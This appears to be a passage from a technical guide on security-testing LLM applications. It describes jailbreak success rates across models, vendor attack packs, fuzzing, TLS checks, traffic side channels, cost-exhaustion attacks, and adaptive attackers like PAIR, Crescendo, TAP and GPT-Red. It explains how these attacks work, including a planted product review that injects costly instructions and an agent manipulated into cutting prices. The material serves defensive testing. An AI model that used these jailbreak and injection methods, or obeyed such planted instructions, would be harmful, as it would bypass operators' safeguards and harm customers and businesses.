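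The success rates of fixed attacks on language models have declined, though unevenly. Xu and colleagues tested their 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using goals from HarmBench. Four of the attacks are easy to store in a library because they need neither feedback from the target nor a second model. Flip reorders the text of the request, Multijail uses other languages, CipherChat uses ciphers, and CodeAttacker uses the coding template. The table gives the success rates of these four attacks, in percent, on five of the models.

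| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | o1-mini (2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | Qwen3-235B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 62.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 73.5 |
| CodeAttacker | 49.5 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 80.0 |
| Multijail | 68.5 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |
| CipherChat | 9.5 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 15.5 | 50.0 |

Multijail best fits the idea that attacks become less effective as they age, since its success rate was lower on every newer model. By contrast, CipherChat worked better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because the later model was better at reading ciphers. Qwen3 was also more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to three of the four attacks, so the developer's choices can matter more than the release date.

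Xu and colleagues considered whether newer models did better only because their training data included HarmBench. They ran two more experiments and concluded that exposure to the dataset could not fully explain the improvement. But HarmBench supplied the goals, and the attack methods had also been public for some time, so a model could learn to recognise those methods whatever the goal.

Those models are old by late 2026. Franco tested newer ones from Anthropic through their standard interface, without the filters an application might add. Five judge models reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. The six fixed disguises succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and in 17 of 46,956 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which explores many prompts and develops the promising ones, succeeded in 8.52% of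 cases against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5.

The contrast is somewhat smaller than it looks from these percentages, because Franco counted each disguise as a separate attempt but each TAP search, with all its prompts, as a single one. If the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 all involved different goals, the fixed disguises succeeded on 80 of 7,826 goals, or about 1%. TAP's 8.52% is roughly 8 times that rate, rather than 50 times.

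A later release may also be less resistant than its predecessor. Franco also tried persuasive prompts, which an attacker model writes afresh without feedback from the target. They succeeded on 0.42% of goals against Fable 5 and on 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. A newer attacker model wrote the prompts for the later test, so the size of the change is uncertain. Fable 5.1's resistance to the fixed disguises is unknown because Franco did not run them on it.

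Old prompts also remain useful against weaker models. In tests of small models with the 73 collected jailbreaks, 49 of the 53 completed replies from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters were vulnerable. A company that runs such a model on its own hardware could find serious problems with a free list of jailbreaks from the internet. But once a model resists nearly every prompt in a list, the results of further runs mostly reflect the age of the prompts.

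### What a new pack each month adds

Vendors replace the prompts as they age. When CalypsoAI launched its product in 2025, it claimed to release more than 10,000 new signature attacks every month. F5 repeated the figure after buying the company, and Datacentre Solutions still reported it in April 2026. All three statements trace back to the vendor, not to an independent count.

It is also unclear what the vendor counts as one attack. If the monthly figure includes converted copies of the same prompt, as the totals in F5's ready-made campaign appear to, 10,000 attacks would be about 1,400 different prompts in seven forms each. The number of new ideas would be even smaller, since that campaign contained only seven signature vectors. A buyer would learn more from the number of new vectors in each pack and their success rates on recent models than from the total.

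A new fixed attack can be very effective. According to F5, Adversarial Tales had an average success rate of 71.3% across 26 models from nine providers, ranging from 35% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% on Qwen3 Max. These figures are not directly comparable with Franco's because the models, goals and judging differ. But they suggest that Base64 and DAN-style prompts have very low success rates because they are familiar, not because their text is fixed.

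New packs make results harder to compare over time. CalypsoAI's *Beyond Human Hackers* (2025) reported that the security scores of all leading models dropped by 12.5%, probably an average, when the company introduced its agent-made packs. CalypsoAI presented the drop as evidence of a growing threat from AI attackers, but the company had changed its own test, so the models may not have become weaker. Between June and July 2026, Opus 4.8 fell from 91.62 to 89.67 on CASI, F5's composite security score (higher is better). F5 does not give a reason, and either the new attacks or a change in the model could explain the drop.

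A tester can separate the two by running the old and new packs against the same target on the same day. The old pack's result can be compared with last month's, and the new pack's result becomes the baseline for next month.

### Retesting after a repair

Suppose a fictional prompt from the June pack gets the online shop's assistant to promise a price below the listed one. The shop might rewrite the system prompt, add a filter or have ordinary code check every price before the reply goes out. F5 sells a tool for this step, AI Remediate, which generates guardrails (input and output filters) from the failures a campaign finds.

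The shop should first resend the exact prompt that worked, more than once, using the same pack, converter and success check. If the prompt originally succeeded 30% of the time, it would fail a single retest 70% of the time even without a repair, but it would fail all of ten independent retests only about 3% of the time. The shop should then rerun the rest of the pack, because a new system prompt can weaken the assistant's resistance to other attacks.

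A filter that recognises only the stored text would pass all of these tests. *PatchBench* (2026) addresses this problem for activation patching, a repair method that changes a model's internal values while it runs. Its 400 manually verified jailbreaks all worked on the model being repaired, since a prompt that the model already refuses leaves nothing to fix. After the repair, the benchmark tests whether the model also resists paraphrased, reformatted and translated versions of each jailbreak, and whether it still answers harmless prompts with similar wording.

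The shop can do the same on a small scale. Someone who did not build the repair could write twenty new versions of the prompt, varying the story and layout and using a few of the languages the shop's customers speak. If these succeed while the original fails, the repair has blocked only the original wording, and the weakness remains. If they fail too, a new pack of attacks can show whether other vectors still produce the forbidden promise.

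*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that a small trained addition to Gemma 9B reduced the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR, from 100% to 0%. The researchers trained the addition on a separate dataset of harmful requests, so it is less likely to have simply memorised the attacks. But a model that refused every request would also score 0%, so the result should be read alongside a test on harmless requests.

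F5 evaluates the guardrails from AI Remediate with the F1 score, which takes false alarms into account. It combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that were real attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the guardrail flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A guardrail that catches 95 of 100 attacks from the June pack and wrongly flags 20 of 100 harmless prompts would have an F1 score of 0.88. If it caught only 40 of 100 reworded attacks, with the same false alarms, its score would fall to 0.50. A good F1 score therefore means little if the guardrail was developed using the same attacks it is tested on.

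*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* avoided this by building its training data from HarmBench and reporting success rates on two other collections of attacks. It used additional datasets to check for excessive refusals. The shop could likewise set aside some of its successful prompts before the repair begins and show them to the developers only after the retest.

When the repair holds, the shop adds the original prompt and its variants to its own regression set, which it runs after every change to the model, the system prompt or the filters. The shop should keep them there even if the vendor later drops the attack from its monthly packs. The vendor removes prompts that have stopped working on popular models, but the shop needs to know whether a later change has brought back the failure in its own assistant.

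## Testing the service around the model (operational attacks)

The shop's assistant could refuse every prompt in an attack pack and still have serious weaknesses. One badly formed request might crash it, or a few thousand expensive ones might run up a large bill overnight. Testers look for these weaknesses with operational attacks, which are traditional application-security tests adapted to AI.

F5's getting-started guide lists fuzzing and TLS as examples of operational attacks. CalypsoAI's support page lists denial-of-service simulations, which overwhelm an endpoint (the address where a service receives requests), and resource exhaustion, which uses inputs that are malformed or need a lot of computation. CalypsoAI's product page, *Inference Red-Team*, describes the aim as finding weak points an attacker could use to crash the system, slow it down or use up its resources.

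The two lists overlap, since fuzzers also send malformed inputs. But the only operational attacks in F5's ready-made "All Attacks" campaign were fuzzing and TLS, so a team that has run it may not have tested the service under heavy load.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer can corrupt a request to a language model at two levels. The outer level is the message to the server, usually in JSON, a text format with named fields such as the conversation so far and the maximum length of the reply. The fuzzer might leave out a field, ask for a reply of negative length or put a number where text is required. The inner level is the text that the model will read. The fuzzer might fill this text with random letters, invisible control characters or the same character repeated ten thousand times.

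Corrupting the outer level tests ordinary code. If that code works properly, it rejects the request and the model never sees it.

After each input, the tester records the status code (the number a web server returns to report the outcome), the text of any error message and the response time, then checks that a normal request still works. A code in the 400s is usually the right response to a malformed request, because it means the server detected the problem and rejected the request. A code in the 500s means the server itself failed. A single failure may be harmless, but an attacker who finds an input that reliably crashes the service can keep sending it. An error message is also a failure if it reveals file paths, access keys or part of the system prompt.

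A server error makes an attempt unusable in a signature attack, which sends a stored prompt, but after a fuzzing input the error may be the finding. A tool that discards all failed requests before calculating its results would therefore discard the crashes too. The tester should also compare the errors with the server's logs, because a crash and a network fault can look the same from outside the server.

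F5's ready-made campaign sent only 192 fuzzing inputs. Fuzzers for ordinary software often run a program millions of times, which is practical when each run takes a fraction of a second. A language model is slower, and its provider charges for every token. The shop can avoid most of the delay and expense by temporarily replacing the model with a stub, a small program that always returns the same reply. It can then send a very large number of malformed messages to its own code and save a few hundred inputs for the real model.

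Another drawback of purely random input is that the first check in the code rejects most of it. F5's community site describes how Google's open-source security team used a language model to write fuzzing inputs for ordinary software. These inputs were valid in both form and meaning, so they could reach code that random characters rarely would.

For the inner level, testers can add glitch tokens, which are text fragments that a model handles strangely, often because they rarely appeared in its training data. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends keeping a list of these tokens and scanning the model's output for them before the application feeds it back to the model. Testers can also use the list as input for a fuzzer.

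A fuzzing result is only useful to a developer who can reproduce it. The tool should save each input, or at least the seed (the starting number a program uses to generate its random sequence). With the same seed and fuzzer version, the developer can send identical inputs after the repair.

### The TLS check

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts connections to websites and other online services. In an opening exchange called the handshake, the two sides agree on a version of TLS and a cipher suite, which is a set of encryption algorithms. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and both sides derive a secret key that they use to encrypt everything they send afterwards.

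All of this happens before anyone sends a prompt, so a tester can check the connection without using the model. Testers usually connect many times, offering the server a single protocol version or cipher suite each time, and record which ones it accepts. The server fails if it accepts an option outside the permitted list, even one that most browsers would never choose.

F5 compares the results with the "Modern" configuration from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Version 5.7 of Mozilla's *Server Side TLS* sets these requirements for it:

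- TLS 1.3 only, with no older version
- three permitted cipher suites, from which the client chooses
- key exchange with one of three methods (X25519, P-256 or P-384)
- an ECDSA certificate on the P-256 curve, valid for 90 days
- a header, lasting two years, that tells browsers to use only encrypted connections to the site

The requirements have since changed. *TLS defaults are outdated including missing X25519MLKEM768* (zandoodle, 2026), written in June 2026 for the developers of Prosody, an open-source chat server, lists the changes since version 5.7. The most important for the Modern configuration is the addition of X25519MLKEM768, a key exchange that combines the existing X25519 method with one designed to withstand quantum computers. It protects against someone who records encrypted traffic now to decrypt it years later. Kwiatkowski and colleagues defined its use in TLS 1.3 in an internet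 specification published in August 2026.

A mailing-list post is second-hand evidence of what a guideline contains, though Matthew Wild replied for Prosody that the project was already preparing a matching update. Mozilla's wiki is little help because its page *Security/Server Side TLS* now directs the public to a community working group outside Mozilla.

"Mozilla's Modern configuration" therefore no longer describes a test precisely. Wild pointed out that the maintainers had rewritten each profile but kept its old name, and suggested storing a version number with the profile. Mozilla had offered something similar, with a permanent file for each version and a rolling file that could change without warning. If a testing tool uses the rolling file, an unchanged server can pass one month and fail the next. F5's guide does not state which version its check uses, so a tester should ask and record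 the answer in the report.

Failing F5's check doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake. Mozilla recommended its "Intermediate" configuration, which also allows TLS 1.2, for the vast majority of services, and a shop that followed this advice would fail. Mozilla's "Modern" configuration excludes phones with Android versions before 10 and Safari versions before 12.1, which might matter to a shop but hardly matters to a service that only recent programs use. However, standards are moving towards the stricter rule. A July 2026 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force says that new protocols using TLS must require version 1.3 (IETF (2026)).

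A server can even fail because it is ahead of the guideline. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) compared servers' TLS settings with four sets of recommendations. Insecure or outdated options were rare but persistent, and servers adopted new developments much faster than the official guidelines could cover them. For example, the key exchanges in version 5.7 do not include X25519MLKEM768, so a strict comparison with that version would mark down a server for offering better protection.

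The tester must also know whose server the check examined. If the campaign targets the shop's rented model, the check covers the connection to the provider's server. Customers connect to the shop's own website, which may have different settings and needs a separate test.

### What an encrypted connection still reveals

A passed TLS check is no evidence about the model's behaviour, because a correctly configured server can host a model that answers every forbidden question. The check is also only partial evidence about privacy.

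Many assistants stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the text but preserves its size, apart from a small constant $C$:

$$\text{size of encrypted data} = \text{size of original data} + C$$

Someone on the same network can therefore see the size and arrival time of each piece of a reply. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether that pattern reveals the topic of a conversation. It assumes an attacker who can record the traffic but cannot decrypt it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or a person on the same café Wi-Fi.

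They chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. To stop providers from answering with cached replies, they made every query unique by inserting extra spaces. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that had been left out of the training data.

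For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a combined measure of precision and recall. Sizes alone were enough in most cases. Google's Gemini models (roughly 82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (roughly 71% to 78%) leaked less. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that these services may send tokens in larger groups.

They also estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, which is closer to real surveillance. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could find 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms.

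That projection is fragile, because each model answered at most 11,716 background questions. A classifier might find 10% of the relevant conversations and raise one false alarm per 11,716 background ones. Among 10,000 background conversations and one relevant one, it would average 0.85 false alarms and 0.1 correct identifications, so only about one in ten of its alerts would be right. With an experiment of this size, it is hard to distinguish that classifier from one that raises no false alarms. The high scores on the experiment's own mix of questions are better supported and are enough to show that the traffic leaks information about the topic.

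McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and injecting extra packets. Each defence weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. Microsoft's announcement of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), reports that the company helped several vendors reduce the risk. The tested models included GPT-4o mini and Grok 2, which are now old, so the scores may not apply to current services.

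A company can test its own assistant by recording the encrypted traffic during a few streamed replies and checking whether the packet sizes follow the token lengths. If they do, the company could switch off streaming. An observer would then see only the total length of a reply, but customers would have to wait for the whole answer. The added privacy may not justify the delay for a shop, but a service that gives legal or medical advice has more reason to accept it.

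Reply times can also leak information to other customers. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zheng and colleagues on services that reuse stored computations when two prompts start alike or have similar meanings. This reuse makes the second reply noticeably faster, so an attacker can guess what someone else has asked. A tester with two accounts can check for this by sending an unusual prompt from the first and then timing the reply to the same prompt from the second.

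### Exhausting the service

OWASP uses the term "unbounded consumption" for an application that lets users make excessive and uncontrolled use of a model. The consequences include outages, slow service, financial loss, and theft of the model by someone who collects enough of its answers to train a copy. Unbounded consumption was tenth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, drawing on thousands of real incidents, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that unbounded consumption is now sixth.

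According to the 2025 entry, an attacker can cause the problem by sending a flood of inputs of varying lengths or by repeatedly exceeding the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Single queries that need unusually heavy computation can also cause it. OWASP calls an attack "denial of wallet" if its purpose is to run up the bill of a service that pays per use.

Language models are especially exposed to this because a short request can lead to a very long reply. Limiting the input size gives little protection against a customer who asks for a separate, detailed comparison of every product in the catalogue. Reasoning models can be expensive even if the answer is one sentence, because they generate a long chain of intermediate steps first. Providers usually charge for those steps as output, so a tester has to read the token counts in the usage record instead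 of measuring the visible reply.

A convenient measure is the cost amplification:

$$\text{cost amplification} = \frac{\text{cost of the attack request}}{\text{cost of an ordinary request}}$$

Suppose an ordinary question to the shop's assistant produces 300 output tokens and an attack produces 12,000. The amplification is 40, counting only output tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, 10,000 ordinary requests cost $30 and 10,000 attack requests cost $1,200.

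Including the cost of input lowers the ratio. The assistant might send the model 2,000 tokens of instructions and help pages with every question, at $2 per million tokens. An ordinary request then costs $0.007 and an attack request $0.124, an amplification of about 18. A report should therefore state which costs it includes and also give the increase in dollars, which is $1,170 in both calculations.

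The tester sends requests that should produce long output or long reasoning, and records the tokens, cost and time for each. Some should be requests that a real customer might make, because no filter will recognise those as attacks. The shop needs to set the limit beforehand, for example that no request may cost more than five times the ordinary amount. If the shop capped output at 1,000 tokens, including reasoning, the amplification in the first calculation would fall from 40 to about 3.3, and 10,000 attack requests would cost $100.

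The cap has to suit the model. If the model's reasoning uses up the whole allowance, the customer gets no answer, so the shop should also test ordinary questions with the cap in place.

Long replies take up server time as well as money. Imagine a server that can work on 50 requests at once and generates 100 tokens a second for each. An ordinary reply takes 3 seconds and an attack reply takes two minutes. A single account could keep the server full with only 25 attack requests a minute, well below a limit of 60. Real servers share capacity in more complicated ways, but the example shows why limiting requests per minute is a weak defence by itself. A limit on tokens per account, or on how many requests one account can have in progress, deals with the problem more directly.

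A spending limit for the whole application protects the shop's budget, but an attacker can use up the day's allowance and shut off the assistant for everyone until the next day. OWASP recommends quotas for individual users, timeouts for resource-intensive operations, and monitoring that detects unusual consumption.

An attacker can use prompt injection for an operational attack by making other customers' requests consume extra compute. If the assistant retrieves product reviews, an attacker could post one containing a long logical puzzle and an instruction to solve it first. Every customer who asks about that product might then trigger the extra reasoning. The final answer could still be correct and polite, so a judge that reads only the reply might find nothing wrong. Per-customer quotas would not stop the attack because the extra compute is spread across many innocent customers' accounts.

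Agents can also multiply costs, since one request can start a series of model calls and tool calls. An agent that receives an error from the order system might try the same lookup hundreds of times. The tester can replace the tool with a stand-in that returns errors, then count the calls. OWASP's advice to limit queued actions and total actions applies here.

### Load tests

In a load test, the tester sends many ordinary requests to find out how the service behaves as traffic rises and whether it recovers when traffic falls.

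Suppose the shop's assistant receives five requests a second at its busiest. Once the model provider has agreed to the test, the tester might start at one request a second, rise slowly to ten, stay there for half an hour and then return to one. The requests should resemble real traffic in their length and mix of topics, because the service might answer thousands of identical questions from a cache.

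The test needs definite criteria for failure. The shop could require that, at twice the normal peak, 95% of replies begin within four seconds, fewer than 1% of requests fail, and response times return to normal within five minutes of the peak. An average would be less informative. If 90 replies begin after one second and 10 after a minute, the average is 6.9 seconds, which is not close to any user's actual wait.

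The tester should use at least two accounts, one that sends the flood and one that behaves like a normal customer. If the server returns a "too many requests" message to the first account, the rate limit is working. If the second account gets the same message, the attacker has denied service to other people. A test with a single account can't distinguish the two. An attacker may also spread the flood over many accounts, so the shop should repeat the test with its traffic divided among, say, twenty.

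OWASP recommends graceful degradation for services that can't keep up with demand, so that part of the service keeps working instead of all of it failing. The assistant might give shorter answers or send customers to a plain search page while order tracking continues to work. Testers can check for this with a load test.

As with fuzzing, replacing the model with a stub makes the test much cheaper. The test shows whether the shop's own code can handle the traffic, as long as the stub takes about as long to answer as the model would. It can't show whether the provider has enough capacity or what happens when the provider's rate limit takes effect. The shop can imitate that limit by making the stub reject some requests.

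### How operational and signature attacks compare

The two types of attack are easiest to tell apart in cases like a stored role-play prompt, which tests the model's refusals, and a TLS check, which never reaches the model. Fuzzing is the borderline case because F5's definition covers inputs that make the model break but also mentions wrong answers and the release of sensitive information, failures that testers usually look for with prompts.

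A wrong answer is hard to define when the input is nonsense, so a tester can start with a question that has a known answer, such as how many days a customer has to return an item, and add random characters around it. If the assistant gives 30 days for the clean question and 90 for the noisy one, the noise has exposed a fault that a simple program can detect. Leaks of invented customer data are also easy to detect. For most other content, the tester needs a judge to read the replies, which makes fuzzing slower and less certain.

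The names of techniques don't help much in telling operational attacks from prompt attacks either. CalypsoAI lists a token-repeating tool as a converter because the repetition can get a forbidden prompt past a filter. Without a forbidden prompt, the same repetition would be a fuzzing input. Inputs that a language model has written to make sense to the target are even closer to ordinary prompt attacks.

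It is more practical to classify each finding by what failed. If a control character crashes the program that reads the request, a software engineer has to repair the code. If a string of random letters makes the model recite its system prompt, the finding belongs with the other prompt attacks and should be retested like them, with new variants. A single fuzzing run can produce both kinds of finding, and a report that gives only one total for "fuzzing" does not distinguish them.

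The types of attack also age differently. A malformed message, unlike an old attack pack, remains a fair test of new code because a programmer can reintroduce an old mistake at any time. A TLS check becomes outdated when the recommendations change. Cost tests have to be repeated whenever the shop changes its model, because the new one may reason for longer or have a different price.

The table compares the two types on these points. Testers don't average operational results with the others because what counts as success differs between them.

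| | Signature attacks | Operational attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Layer tested | The model's refusals and the filters around it | The connection, the server's code, its capacity and the budget |
| Input | Stored prompts with a forbidden goal | Malformed messages, handshake offers, expensive requests or large numbers of ordinary ones |
| Success check | A judge or a rule examines the reply | A program examines status codes, settings, times or token counts; fuzzing may also need a judge |
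| Repeatability | The text is identical each time, but the model's answers vary | High for TLS and for fuzzing with saved inputs; lower for load and cost tests, which depend on other traffic and on the length of the replies |
| Who repairs a failure | The people responsible for the model, the system prompt or the filters | Software engineers, the hosting company or the model provider |
| How fast the test ages | Often quickly, as developers train models against known prompts | Slowly for malformed messages; with each new guideline for TLS; with each change of model or price for cost tests |

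## Letting an attacker model learn from the replies (adaptive attacks)

When a stored prompt fails, the campaign moves on to the next one, even if the reply shows why the target refused. A human attacker would read that reply and try something different. An adaptive attack automates this with a second language model, the attacker model.

### The loop

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the shop's assistant will reveal the delivery address of test customer B. An adaptive attack works like this:

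1. The attacker model receives the goal, perhaps with a description of the target and some general tactics.
2. It writes a prompt, and the program sends it to the target.
3. A judge reads the reply and scores how close it came to the goal.
4. The attacker model reads the reply and the score, then revises its prompt.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

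A graded score helps the attacker model more than a pass or fail. The judge might give 1 out of 10 to a flat refusal and 5 to a reply that confirms B has an open order but withholds the address. With pass or fail, both replies would get the same score, so the attacker model couldn't tell from it that the second attempt came closer.

PAIR is close to this basic form. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which compares several jailbreak methods, lets PAIR query the target up to five times. The target doesn't see the earlier prompts, so a clumsy first attempt can't make it more likely to refuse later ones.

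Five tries would succeed more often than one even if the attacker model learned nothing from the replies. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of learning from the effect of extra tries in an experiment at OpenAI. The same attacker model attacked a GPT-5-series model either in independent tries or in the same number of sequential tries, where it saw the result of each. More tries helped in both cases, but the sequential attacker succeeded more often for the same number of tries, especially when that number was large.

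### Escalating conversations and search trees

In Crescendo, the escalating attack described in F5's guide, the target has the whole conversation in its context, and the attacker model builds on the target's earlier replies. No single message has to contain the full request, so a filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing to block.

Help Net Security's *Scenario* describes a free tool from LangWatch that runs Crescendo in four phases. The first turns are friendly questions, the middle ones add hypotheticals and claims of authority, and the last ones apply the most pressure. A second model scores progress after every exchange and adjusts the strategy.

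Scenario also wipes the target's memory between attempts, while the attacker model keeps a record of every failure. Rogerio Chaves, LangWatch's chief technology officer, says this asymmetry reflects how real adversarial conversations work. That is a fair assumption if anyone can open a new chat with the shop's assistant, but it overstates the attacker's advantage if the assistant keeps earlier sessions in memory or the shop locks accounts after repeated refusals.

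*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes TAP as a method in which an attacker model expands and prunes a tree of candidate prompts. For example, a program might write four revisions of each of its five best prompts, send all 20 to the target and keep the five with the highest scores. Ten such rounds would take 200 queries. Without pruning, a program that started with one prompt and wrote four revisions of every prompt would have more than a million prompts in the tenth round alone.

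The tree protects against a weakness of PAIR, which can use its whole budget refining an idea that will never work. But pruning can discard a promising branch too early, for instance when a prompt needed one more revision to succeed.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR, Crescendo and TAP can all use an attacker model without further training. During a search, the model learns only by reading the record of that search so far, and without that record it starts the next search from scratch. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model tries many attacks and receives a reward for those that succeed, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make similar attacks more likely.

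The resulting attacker may not need any feedback during the campaign. Jailbreak-R1, one of the methods in *Not All Turns Matter*, trains a model to write single-turn prompts. The model first learns by imitation, then is trained to produce diverse attacks, and finally successful ones. It learns from many replies during training, but these need not come from the system under test.

F5's Agentic Warfare fits the basic loop and lets users add converters. In F5's sample Crescendo run, one goal with one converter has a total of 1, which suggests that F5 counts a whole conversation as one attack. Comparing that total with the thousands of signature prompts in the ready-made campaign would understate how much testing the adaptive part does. The guide does not state how many turns the agent gets or which model acts as the attacker, so a tester who wants to compare results would need to ask for both.

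F5's agent attack prompts fall between signature and adaptive attacks. They apply the signature library's vectors and converters to the customer's own goal. For example, the agent could put the request for customer B's address inside a new story. The target's developers can't have trained it on that exact text, though they may well have trained it on fictional framings in general. Franco's persuasive prompts also fell between signature and adaptive attacks.

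### GPT-Red

The largest published attempt to train an attacker model is OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as it does for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. The main purpose was to find prompt injections and use them to make later models more resistant.

Wallace and colleagues wanted the attacker to generalise to models, tools and scenarios absent from its training. They also wanted diverse attacks, even for the same goal, because a defender learns little from many versions of one attack. Finally, the attacks had to be valid, meaning that a real attacker could carry them out. A real attacker might control part of a web page that an agent reads, but not the agent's search tool, so an attack that alters the tool would not be valid.

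The attacker, GPT-Red, and the defenders are trained against each other through self-play. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results. The program chooses a defender, a malicious goal and where the attack will go, such as the text of one search result. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before it submits a final version. Automated checks then look for rule-breaking, and an invalid attack gets no reward. The program inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue.

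GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Without the task requirement, the defender could earn rewards by doing nothing. Both models learn from each round. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red's old attacks stop earning rewards, so it has to find new ones.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of strategies. One would expect this, since an attacker with a reliable strategy gains little reward by looking for another. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses reduced the problem. In one test, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses in particular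 models.

A company that trains an attacker model only against its own assistant may run into the same collapse. Its report could list 500 successful attempts that all exploit one weakness, and after fixing it, the company would know little about any others.

*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account, compares GPT-Red with human testers in a copy of a public prompt-injection contest. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Part of the gap comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test its drafts.

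GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real agent: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. In another test, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. Ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress in the easy scenarios but stalled in the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

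OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues also held back whole scenarios and classes of attack from the training, and GPT-5.6's resistance to those ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These held-out results are probably a better guide to how it would do against an attack it has not seen, because the 0.05% figure comes from an attacker it was trained against.

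All of these results come from OpenAI, which keeps GPT-Red inside the company, so outsiders can't reproduce them. GPT-Red has also had less training on multi-turn attacks, images and jailbreaks for forbidden content, which are a large part of many campaigns.

### Defences that looked nearly perfect

Results against fixed attacks can badly overstate how well a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including special instructions, extra training, separate filters and hidden checks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them. The team checked all the attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

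On one benchmark for agents, two of the defences had kept fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One filter did somewhat better than most of the others, but adapted attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

These percentages don't predict how often the shop's customers would get past such a defence. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, and in some tests gave the attacker information a customer wouldn't have. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what a shop receives.

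If a vendor offers the shop a filter that blocks 99% of a public attack list, the shop should therefore run an adaptive attack with the filter in place before relying on that number. The attack has to target the filter and the model together, because a prompt that the model would obey is no use to an attacker if the filter always catches it.

### One message or a whole conversation

An adaptive attack doesn't have to be a multi-turn conversation. PAIR, for example, revises single prompts. People often confuse adaptive attacks with multi-turn ones. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) cites Nasr and colleagues as evidence that multi-turn attacks are stronger, but Nasr and colleagues compared fixed attacks with adapted ones.

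Chang and colleagues at Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) without knowing what safeguards, if any, were in place. For the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts from Cisco's own collection. For the multi-turn test, they used 96 malicious goals and five strategies: Crescendo, splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, role-play, ambiguous context, and reframing a request after a refusal. Conversations averaged 5 to 10 turns, and GPT-3.5 Turbo served as both attacker and judge.

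The average attack success rate was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for conversations. Qwen3-32B had the largest gap, from 12.70% to 86.18%, and Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had the smallest, from 15.33% to 25.86%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma did better because Google put more effort into alignment. Its small size could also explain the result, because it may lose track of a long conversation before it can give a harmful answer.

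*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) made the same comparison for 15 closed models, with 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows the success rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Single-turn (%) | Multi-turn (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
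| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |

Most models did worse in multi-turn conversations, but all three of Amazon's did better. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, but a buyer who looked only at the single-turn column would rank it well below Gemini 3 Pro. The two Grok rows come from the same model with one setting changed, so a campaign report needs to record the target's settings as well as its name.

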